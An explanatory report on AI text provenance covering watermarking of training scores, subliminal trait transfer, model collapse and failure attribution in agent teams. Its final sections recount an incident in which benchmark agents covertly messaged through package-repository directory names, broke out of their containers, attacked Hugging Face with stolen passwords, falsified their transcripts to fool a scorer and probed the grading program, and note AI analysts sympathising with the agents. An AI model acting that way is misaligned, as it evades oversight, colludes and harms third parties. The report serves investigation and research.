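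A positive test is strong evidence that a model trained on text with a particular company's watermark. It doesn't show which documents were responsible, or whether the developer copied them deliberately, bought them in a dataset or collected them in an ordinary web crawl. A single cement report would have no detectable effect on a model that also trained on billions of other pages. A negative result is harder to interpret, since the model may have trained on text from systems that don't watermark their output or whose watermark keys the tester doesn't have. The experiments covered fine-tuning on small datasets, so they don't show how much watermarked text a web-scale corpus would need for the test to detect it.

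### When only scores pass between models

One model can influence another without writing any of its training text. A developer can have a student model answer questions, have a second model score the answers, and train the student to get higher scores. Every word in the training data comes from the student, so an ordinary text watermark can't show the second model's influence.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the scores used to train a student model. The company that runs the scoring model secretly registers a set of arbitrary preferences, such as "So" over "Therefore" before a conclusion, or one correct way of solving a programming problem over another. If an answer earns at least 60 out of 100 and shows the preferred option, the scoring model adds 5 points. If it shows the other option, the model subtracts 5. Two answers that each deserve 80 would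 get 85 and 75. Over many rounds of training, the student learns to choose the registered option more often.

With a single preference, the student's correct answers followed that preference 6 to 65 percentage points more often than those of a student trained on ordinary scores. With four preferences at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and scoring model. The marked scores had little effect on the students' accuracy.

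An auditor needs only the student's answers to detect the mark. The auditor measures how closely they follow the registered preferences and compares the result with reference models that never received the marked scores. All eight marked students scored higher than all 100 of their references, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the detection threshold. But a comparison with 100 references can't put the probability of a chance result below 1 in 101, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the token tests. Building the reference pool could also be expensive for a large model.

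Li and colleagues found that the mark remained detectable after ordinary further training. A developer who knew the registered preferences could largely remove it by training directly against them, which reduced the effect in one setting to 1.8 percentage points. A complete record of where such a student's wording came from would list only the student, so the developer would need a log of the training run to identify the scoring model.

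### Traits that content filters miss

Removing harmful or unwanted content from a model's output doesn't necessarily make that output safe to train on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of correctly formatted numbers, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them without the instruction. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

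A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. This time the teacher gave harmful answers because the researchers had trained it on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from a normal model.

The trait generally passed on only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't make an unrelated Qwen model prefer owls. A theorem in the paper helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher changes slightly, then a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's and generally moves them closer. A filter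 that looks for hidden meaning in the numbers fails because they contain none that a reader could decode.

To detect this risk, a developer needs to know which model produced the data and what that model was developed from, so a label stating only that AI produced it isn't enough. C2PA's optional AI disclosure can name the model, but a text watermark such as Anthropic's identifies only the company. It is unclear how far the effect extends to web text, where output from many unrelated models is mixed with human writing. The risk is clearest when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related one, and that company can record the source when it generates the data.

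## Model collapse and what labels can do about it

Subliminal learning can pass a trait from one model to another in a single round of training. Model collapse builds up more slowly, as developers train each new model on text that earlier models wrote. Ordinary sampling error is enough to cause it, even if the text isn't bad and the teacher isn't harmful.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

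Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people. It then draws 100 made-up heights from that curve, and a second program fits a new curve to those alone. A third program does the same with the second program's heights, and so on. Each program has to estimate the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The standard method, maximum likelihood, uses:

x̄ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

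s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

On average, s² is too small. The program measures distances from the sample's own mean, which always fits the sample at least as well as the true mean does. The expected shortfall equals the variance of x̄, which is σ²/n:

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

The next program starts from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction, so after t generations the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With 100 heights per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

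Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The variance shrinks in most chains but grows enough in a few to keep the average from falling. By a rough calculation, a typical chain of 100 generations keeps about 36% of its variance with the corrected formula and 13% with the uncorrected one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters, because a developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over many.

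Rare cases disappear first. The table compares the original curve with one that has the same mean and 37% of the variance:

| Distance from the mean, in original standard deviations | Original share | Share after the variance falls to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 10% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% |

Mildly unusual heights become about three times rarer, and very unusual ones become almost 4,000 times rarer. Someone who looked only at typical outputs might not notice any change.

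Words and facts can vanish completely. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model learns only from that sample, the fact can't come back. In the simplest version of this process, Shumailov and colleagues show that something with an initial share of q eventually dies out with probability 1 − q. A claim that starts on 1% of pages, whether true or false, therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of ending up as the only claim left.

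### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data. They name two causes besides sampling error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Both errors can also build up over generations.

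To test this on language, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each block. The next generation started again from a pre-trained model and was trained on these continuations. A perfect model would have reproduced the articles exactly.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, but it stayed well below 115, so the later models still learned part of the task. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

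Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also more sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers suspected that repetitive output might be the cause, so they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

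The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this probably made the loss of rare cases worse. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods would over-represent common text even if the model had learned the data perfectly.

### Replacing, accumulating and sampling

In both the bell-curve example and the harsher version of the language experiment, each generation loses the previous generation's training data. Real developers can keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this makes, using linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs.

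The first model learns from T real examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh random noise, and the next model learns from those. If σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs per example, the first model's expected error is:

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each generation's answers replace the old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n generations:

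Error = c × n

If the answers accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set. This shrinks the effect of its noise to 1/i and the squared error to 1/i²:

Error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a middle case, in which developers discard all old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time. The squared error from generation i then shrinks only to 1/i. In multiples of c, the three policies compare as follows:

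| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The middle column keeps growing, although very slowly. More synthetic data helps, but only keeping the original data puts a ceiling on the error.

The researchers also trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Errors on held-out stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the earlier ones. The "real" data in this experiment was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a filter that removed machine-written text would have deleted all of it. For the mathematics, it matters only that the first data set is the one later models should match.

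In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The later models generated faces that varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

A third policy, for developers who may have too much data to train on all of it, is to keep everything and draw a sample of fixed size for each new model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that the error appears to level off under this policy, although nobody had proved that it must. But as the pool grows, each sample contains less of the original data. After ten equal batches, a sample the size of one batch contains about a tenth of the original documents, and could easily miss a fact that appeared in only five of them.

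### Do small amounts of synthetic data do lasting harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also studied regression in *Strong Model Collapse*, but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model. Larger models can make the problem worse. Beyond a certain size they may reduce it, but they don't remove it.

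A simple average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 1% of the examples come from a source whose answers are 10 units too high on average. The average of all the examples will be 0.1 units too high, whether there are a thousand examples or a trillion. More data reduces random error but not this bias. The bias also doesn't grow from one generation to the next, so it sets a minimum error rather than making each generation worse than the last.

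Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as an error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, examined 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team concluded that the model had collapsed, and the other that accumulating data had prevented collapse.

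Whether a given error counts as model collapse can depend on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, a developer with ten batches of real answers would get an error of 0.1c, but one who accumulated one real batch and nine synthetic ones would get 1.55c. Using only the real batch would have given an error of 1c, so the synthetic data made the model worse even though the error stays bounded.

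Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice because developers keep existing data after each training run, data sets are growing, and filters are improving. Collapse would also take a very long time. In a simple model where each generation's data is sampled from the previous generation's and replaces it, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of examples times the diversity of the original data. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the beginning of total collapse.

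This estimate is less reassuring for rare subjects. The web may contain a quadrillion tokens, but only 20 pages may mention a particular cement works. A model's knowledge of the works depends mainly on those 20 pages, so the relevant n in the bell-curve formula is probably closer to 20 than to a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare material, and say it's unclear how much or how fast.

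Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They say that collapse is inevitable without real data, that even a small synthetic proportion can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The first claim holds for a model that trains only on the newest synthetic data, but the second is too strong as a general statement about the web. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises research in which a small synthetic share does considerable damage in some settings, while in others developers can limit or avoid collapse, or even benefit from synthetic data.

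Companies also generate training data on purpose, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes an Nvidia framework for doing so. In the TextSeal distillation test, the student model got much better at school mathematics by training on a larger model's solutions. The result is good evidence that machine-written text can be useful, but the test covers only one generation, a narrow subject and answers that a program can check. It doesn't show what would happen to rare historical facts after ten generations.

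Commercial models have kept improving even though the web already contains a lot of machine-written text, which is evidence against catastrophic model collapse. It is only weak evidence that models aren't losing rare facts, because better training methods and more computing power could hide those losses in overall scores.

### What a perfect label would be worth

The regression results assume that all new data is synthetic, but people still write. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest fitted curve, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart.

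Whether the fitted curve approaches the true one depends on how much new human data enters the pool. Each round adds to a running sum the human share of the new batch times that batch's share of the whole pool. The curve approaches the true one if and only if this sum grows without limit. Any fixed human share above zero is enough. With equal-size batches, the human share can even fall as 1/ln t, where t is the round number, but not as fast as 1/√t. If no new human data arrives, the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its level after the first, entirely human batch.

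Eventual success can take a very long time, however. If r is the human share of each new batch and N is the total number of samples, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N when r is above one half, the same rate as with purely human data. When r is below one half, it falls in proportion to 1/N²ʳ. The amount of data needed to halve the error then rises steeply:

| Human share of new data | Data needed to halve the squared error |
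|---|---|
| Above 50% | 2 times as much |
| 25% | 4 times as much |
| 10% | 32 times as much |
| 1% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |

Perfect authorship labels would let the developer discard every synthetic sample. Turgeman and Tirer measure the benefit by asking how many times more purely human data the unlabelled method would be worth with labels. For a human share above one half, their equations imply a limit of:

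Gain = r / (2r − 1)

When the human share of the data is 90%, perfect labels help about as much as having 1.1 times as much data. At 65%, they help about as much as having 2.2 times as much. New web pages have roughly that human share, if detectors are right that 35% show signs of AI writing. When the human share is below one half, the gain keeps growing as the pool grows. With a million samples, it reaches about 1,000 times at a human share of 5% to 10%, but it is smaller at 1% because there is very little human data to find.

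In this model, labels help modestly at today's proportions and would become much more valuable if machines wrote most new text. The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, which have to learn far more than one mean. The synthetic samples also come from the developer's own latest model, whereas synthetic text on the web comes from many companies' models. Turgeman and Tirer did find a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures. Discarding the generated pictures would have improved the final result far more when they made up 75% of each batch than when they made up 25%. But with large synthetic shares, the image generator stopped improving at some point, which the theory doesn't predict.

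For older text, the crawl date already serves as a simple authorship label. People almost certainly wrote the pages that Common Crawl archived before 2022, so those pages are a large stock of safe training data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers have already collected such data. It can stop a model from forgetting what people had written by then, but it contains nothing about later events.

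### Labels with mistakes

Watermark detectors miss some machine-written text. In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) calculated how much an imperfect detector can help in estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs, such as how often writers use each word in a list. A minimax bound is the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case.

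Without labels, a developer can still correct for synthetic data if they know its share and the previous model's frequencies. Suppose the previous model uses "scarce" in 2% of cases, and 90% of a new batch comes from that model. If the word's frequency in the whole batch is 2.3%, its frequency f among human writers must satisfy:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × f = 2.3%

This gives f = 5%. The correction is fragile because it multiplies any random error in the batch by 1/r, which is ten here, and the squared error by 1/r². A batch of n samples is therefore about as informative as nr² human samples, compared with nr if the developer had perfect labels. With a million samples and a human share of 10%, that is 10,000 instead of 100,000.

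A detector falls somewhere in between. In the simple case where it never flags human text but misses a fraction m of the machine-written samples, Kanabar and Gastpar's formula reduces to:

Improvement = 1 / [r + (1 − r)m]

The table shows how many times more informative a batch becomes:

| Human share | Detector misses none | Misses 1% | Misses 10% | Misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
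| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

Labels can help only a little when most text is human, and even a poor detector provides much of that benefit. They could help enormously when human text is rare, but only if the detector misses almost no machine text. Kanabar and Gastpar prove in general that as the human share approaches zero, watermarks can't make a substantial difference unless the miss rate approaches zero too.

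That result is discouraging for watermarks on the open web, where much machine-written text has no mark that a given developer can detect. Developers would probably miss far more than 10% of it. If human text became rare, they would need another source of data whose origin they could verify.

The bounds also assume that a developer knows more than is realistic. The method uses the exact human share of every batch and the exact word frequencies of the model that produced the rest. A developer could estimate the human share of a web crawl, but nobody knows the combined word frequencies of all the models that contributed to it. Without those frequencies, the developer can't make the correction in the example, so accurate labels would be more useful than the table suggests.

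### Filtering and reweighting without an authorship label

A developer can give machine-written text less weight instead of deleting it. Researchers have calculated the best weights for human and generated data, but Turgeman and Tirer object that this work assumes the two can be separated perfectly. They also cite language-model experiments by Drayson and colleagues as evidence that detection can substantially reduce collapse when it works. Another approach, SIMS, uses labelled synthetic data as a negative example to teach a new model what to avoid. All of these methods depend on knowing which text is machine-written.

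Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to avoid that requirement. They noticed that a fine-tuned model assigns much higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in unfamiliar text. Their loss function, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token that the model being trained already predicts with a probability above a set threshold, such as 90%.

The researchers tested this on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the training data and the researchers added the same amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. Models trained with the new method could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

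The test was harsher than ordinary accumulation because no human text survived unchanged into the next stage. Even so, the researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view that collapse requires unusual conditions. The choice of threshold also matters, since in a bell-curve simulation a threshold of 85% delayed collapse substantially, while 80% could make the variance grow out of control.

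Ignoring tokens that a model predicts confidently protects rare knowledge but doesn't check whether it is true. A model whose training data never mentioned the cement works would assign a low probability to the sentence about its closure. It would then learn from that sentence regardless of who wrote it or whether it was true.

### When selection speeds up collapse

Developers often keep only the synthetic examples that look best. If they favor typical examples, this can reduce diversity much faster than sampling error does. Suppose a program draws heights from a bell curve, discards the 10% farthest from the mean and fits a new curve to the rest. The variance falls to 62% of its original value after one generation and 39% after two, which is about as low as sampling error alone made it after 100 generations with 100 samples each.

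Accumulating data doesn't solve this problem. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every generation keeps the samples closest to the same target, the fitted mean moves to that target and the variance shrinks to zero. This happens even when all the original data stays in the pool, because the selected samples eventually outnumber it. The variance falls quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law.

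Qiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that can't share patient data and checks synthetic records against its own patients. If it treats mostly elderly people, accurate synthetic records of children will look wrong, and the check will remove them. The hospital's model then becomes better at describing its own patients but worse at describing everyone else. Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data, which they found reduced the loss of diversity. Their proof assumes that the selection favours one fixed target throughout and that no new real data arrives, so it doesn't show that quality filters are harmful in general.

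The same mechanism can affect the choice of variables. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies pipelines that first pick the most relevant variables and then fit a model to them. If a pipeline judges relevance using answers from an earlier model, it may drop a variable that matters, and a later model can't recover that variable even if it trains on real answers. In one test, with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables, repeated use of machine-made answers moved the selection away from the variables that real answers would have favoured. More data helps only if the pooled answers still rank the important variables above the others.

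An authorship filter also selects data, and its mistakes aren't random. Open Pangram would remove many human pages in mixed languages, and the SynthSentry test by Myakala and colleagues could remove legal and clinical documents. Applying such a filter to every crawl could cause the kind of loss the developer wanted to prevent.

A filter that reads marks, such as manifests or watermarks, is less likely to have this problem. It rarely removes human text, and whether a page carries a mark depends on the tool that wrote it, not on how unusual the subject is. Marks would still be more common on text from some countries or professions if people there used AI tools more, for instance to translate their own work.

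### Machine-made text and good text

A developer who knows that a machine wrote a page doesn't know whether the page is accurate or useful. Suppose the cement works never closed. An authorship filter and a fact-checker would treat the following texts differently:

| Text | Authorship filter | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| A model's page about the closure | Removes it | Removes it |
| A person's blog post repeating the claim | Keeps it | Removes it |
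| A model's translation of an accurate human report | Removes it | Keeps it |
| 500 accurate model summaries of one famous article | Removes them | Keeps them |

For facts, the fact-checker makes the better decision on both the blog post and the translation, because it checks their content, while the authorship filter checks their wording.

Checking one text at a time can't catch the problem with the 500 summaries of the famous article. Each summary is correct, but together they make the article count 500 times in the training set and leave less room for rare subjects. An authorship label helps, especially if it also names the source, because the developer can then limit how many machine-written versions of the same material to include.

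Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, show how a quality filter can work without authorship information. They trained a small neural network to choose samples that would pull the next estimate back towards one based on samples already labelled "good". The filter prevented collapse in simple distributions without larger samples in each generation. But the developer needs the labelled samples first, and in the experiments a program assigned the labels. For a subject with only 20 web pages, somebody would have to find out which were right.

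## What lost authorship does to oversight

A few wrong labels do little harm in a training set of billions of pages, but they matter more in oversight, where somebody has to decide which agent to repair and whose instructions to revoke. Suppose the cement report turns out to be wrong. The person has the whole conversation between Models A, B and C, and asks another model which of the three caused the error.

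### Finding the agent at fault

Who&When, the benchmark of failed agent runs that Nian and colleagues used to test their watermarks, measures how well models do this job. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built it from 184 transcripts in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team for that question, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand.

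Three experts labelled each transcript with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

In the cement example, Model A's output could have included a note that nobody had checked the web page, and B might then have looked for another source. B could also have not inferred a shortage from one closure. If either change would have prevented the error, the rule assigns it to A, because A acted first. A developer might still prefer to fix B's reasoning. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single label is too rigid for cases like this, and offers a benchmark that keeps each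 annotator's choice and reasons. The choice was also hard for Zhang and colleagues' experts, who spent 84 hours on the labels, about 27 minutes per transcript, and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly picks the half of the transcript that contains the error. At best, GPT-4o found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

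The table compares those early results with results from 2026, for judges that weren't given the correct answer to the team's question. The last row comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
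| All at once, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| All at once, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the decisive step in the assembled teams' runs, which have at most ten steps. Most of the later progress on those runs came from using a better model. Putting the same simple question to Opus 5 instead of GPT-4o raised step accuracy by 33 percentage points, and adding the graphs raised it by another 9. But *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 miss the decisive step in about half of its failed runs.

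The step that caused a failure is hard to find partly because the errors that follow from it are often more conspicuous. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The agent then spends many steps trying and failing to recover, and a judge that looks for obvious trouble will pick one of those later steps.

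Their method, SOAP, passes some of the blame back. It gives each step a score S for how unusual it looks compared with steps from other failed runs. It then uses a model's attention to estimate how much each later step drew on each earlier one, and computes:

New score = S + γB

B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they drew on this one, and γ sets how much of B is added to this step's score. Suppose a wrong click scores 3 and the failed recovery after it, the last step of the run, scores 4. With γ at 0.5, the click rises to 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, while the recovery stays at 4 because nothing follows it. The click now has the higher score, so the method identifies it as the cause of the failure.

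With a small open model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the assembled teams' runs and 34.5% of Magentic-One's. The Magentic-One figure is higher than the one for influence graphs, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on only half of the runs. SOAP found the right step in about 10 of 29 runs, compared with 17 of 58 for influence graphs, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

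Step accuracy can also look better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action that put the customer's goal out of reach. Only 66 runs had one. In the others the agent had stopped too early, and the point where it stopped was by convention labeled as the failure. On their data, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. Several published systems still clearly beat such rules on other data.

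An overseer doesn't always need to know exactly which step caused a failure. When Zhang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's verdicts over all of Magentic-One's failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent that had made the largest number of decisive errors. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use such totals, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

### Transcripts without names

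A judge that finds the decisive step can name the agent only if the transcript shows who took that step. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names and repeated the test. They then used each agent's watermark to put names back:

| Method | Names present | Names removed | Names restored from watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
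| Binary search | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The near-zero results are partly due to the scoring, because a judge that sees no names can't give the right one even if it finds the faulty passage. The recovery when names are restored is also less impressive than it looks, because an auditor with a list of the agents could do better by guessing. The figures with names present match Zhang and colleagues' results for the assembled teams, where choosing at random from that list would be right 29.1% of the time.

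Removing the names also made the decisive step harder to find, although the steps hadn't changed. The step-by-step method's accuracy fell from 25.5% to 10.3%. A name such as "WebSurfer" probably helps the judge work out what an agent was supposed to do, and therefore whether it did it.

A company that has to hide agents' names could replace each one with a consistent pseudonym. The judge would still see which messages came from the same agent, and the company could match the pseudonym in the verdict to the real name. Blurring the boundaries between messages lowered the judge's accuracy less than removing names did. The judge still found the right agent in 25% to 34% of cases when messages were shuffled or partly merged.

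### How a sentence becomes an instruction

Authorship also matters before anything has gone wrong, because how a model should respond to a sentence depends on who wrote it. "Order cement now" is a task if the user wrote it, a suggestion if a colleague did, and only data if it comes from a web page. A model reads all three as tokens in one context window and has to infer the author from the surrounding text.

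Suppose the cement page contains advice that builders should order now. Model A includes the advice in its summary, so B receives it from another agent on the same team. B adds it to the plan it sends to C, and C tells readers to order. The person never asked for purchasing advice, and no model in the chain lied, but each step replaced the advice's apparent source with a more trusted one. An attacker can exploit the same process by hiding a command in a web page.

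If an origin label followed the sentence, B's software could detect that the sentence came from an unknown site. The label would help only if the software also had a rule about which requests from an unknown site are allowed. The same is true of messages from other agents, as a large-scale incident in July 2026 showed.

### Tracing the messages behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same package repository. Some noticed that they could create directories there and began leaving each other messages in the directory names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent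 more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the case.

They had two kinds of record. A copy of the message board contained the texts, which agents had signed with handles of their own choosing. About 1,300 transcripts contained each agent's reasoning and commands, and so what it had read and written. The investigators used AI analysts to connect the two:

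1. An analyst took a message from the board and searched the transcripts for the command that had posted it. This identified the writer.
2. A model read through the transcripts and listed the messages that each agent had responded to in a significant way. This identified the readers who mattered.
3. The model rated from 1 to 5 how much each message had changed what the reader did next.
4. The investigators estimated when each action took place, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock and filled in the times between them.

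To check the first step, METR drew 100 messages at random. The analyst found the exact command behind 93 of them, identified only the likely agent for six, and found nothing for one. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages, though with a sample of 100, the true figure could be slightly below 95%.

The result depended on having nearly all the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. With those, METR found the writers of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found 6. An investigator with that set alone could have read every message on the board without knowing who wrote most of them.

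The estimated times were usually accurate. When METR hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings.

Even an exact order of events doesn't show who influenced whom. Two agents created personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart. The second agent described the mailbox in its transcript as a new convention, and METR believes it had the idea independently. From the messages alone, its mailbox looks like a copy of the first. Some hours later, a different agent did copy the design, after examining a mailbox that had appeared a few minutes earlier. Only a record of what each agent had read can distinguish the two cases.

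With reads and writes linked, METR could follow collective projects that no single transcript explains. One project concerned the program that scored the agents' answers, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a script that would report to the board when the scorer read the answer file. A coordinating agent later assigned others to recruit volunteers with little time left. About half a dozen agents helped one recruit with its script, which revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. In a log of commands, this would appear to be the recruit's work alone, although the idea was 49903's and the instruction came from the coordinator through intermediaries.

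### What the records left open

Some instructions remained hard to trace. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and posted them to the board. METR thinks another agent, MARB051, had given it the job, because 38148c mentioned reporting to "MARB" in its reasoning, but METR isn't certain.

The handles identified agents only weakly, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. The agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. Each posted a public key next to its handle, and others could check later messages against the key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and 429 messages carried signatures. A valid signature ties a message to whoever posted the key, but nothing ties the key to a particular agent, so an impostor could have posted one first.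 At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR could check handles against transcripts, which the agents couldn't do, and found that a handle usually did refer to one agent.

The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent falsified the record of a command or its output. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but that command never ran, and the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

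Linking the log's entries with hashes wouldn't have exposed this, because these entries were already false when the software recorded them. The recorder has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, and these agents had broken out of the container meant to confine them.

All the falsified commands METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. It also can't be certain that the board was intact when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained administrator rights over the system it ran on. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and it thinks later changes are unlikely. Some communication also took place elsewhere, for instance through files on outside services.

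### AI readers of AI transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to rely on AI analysts for most of the reading. The analysts were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. (An unreleased OpenAI research model ran nearly all the others.)

METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The agent had obtained approval from a board made up of other agents taking part in the attack, and a second analyst suggested that, because of this approval, the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

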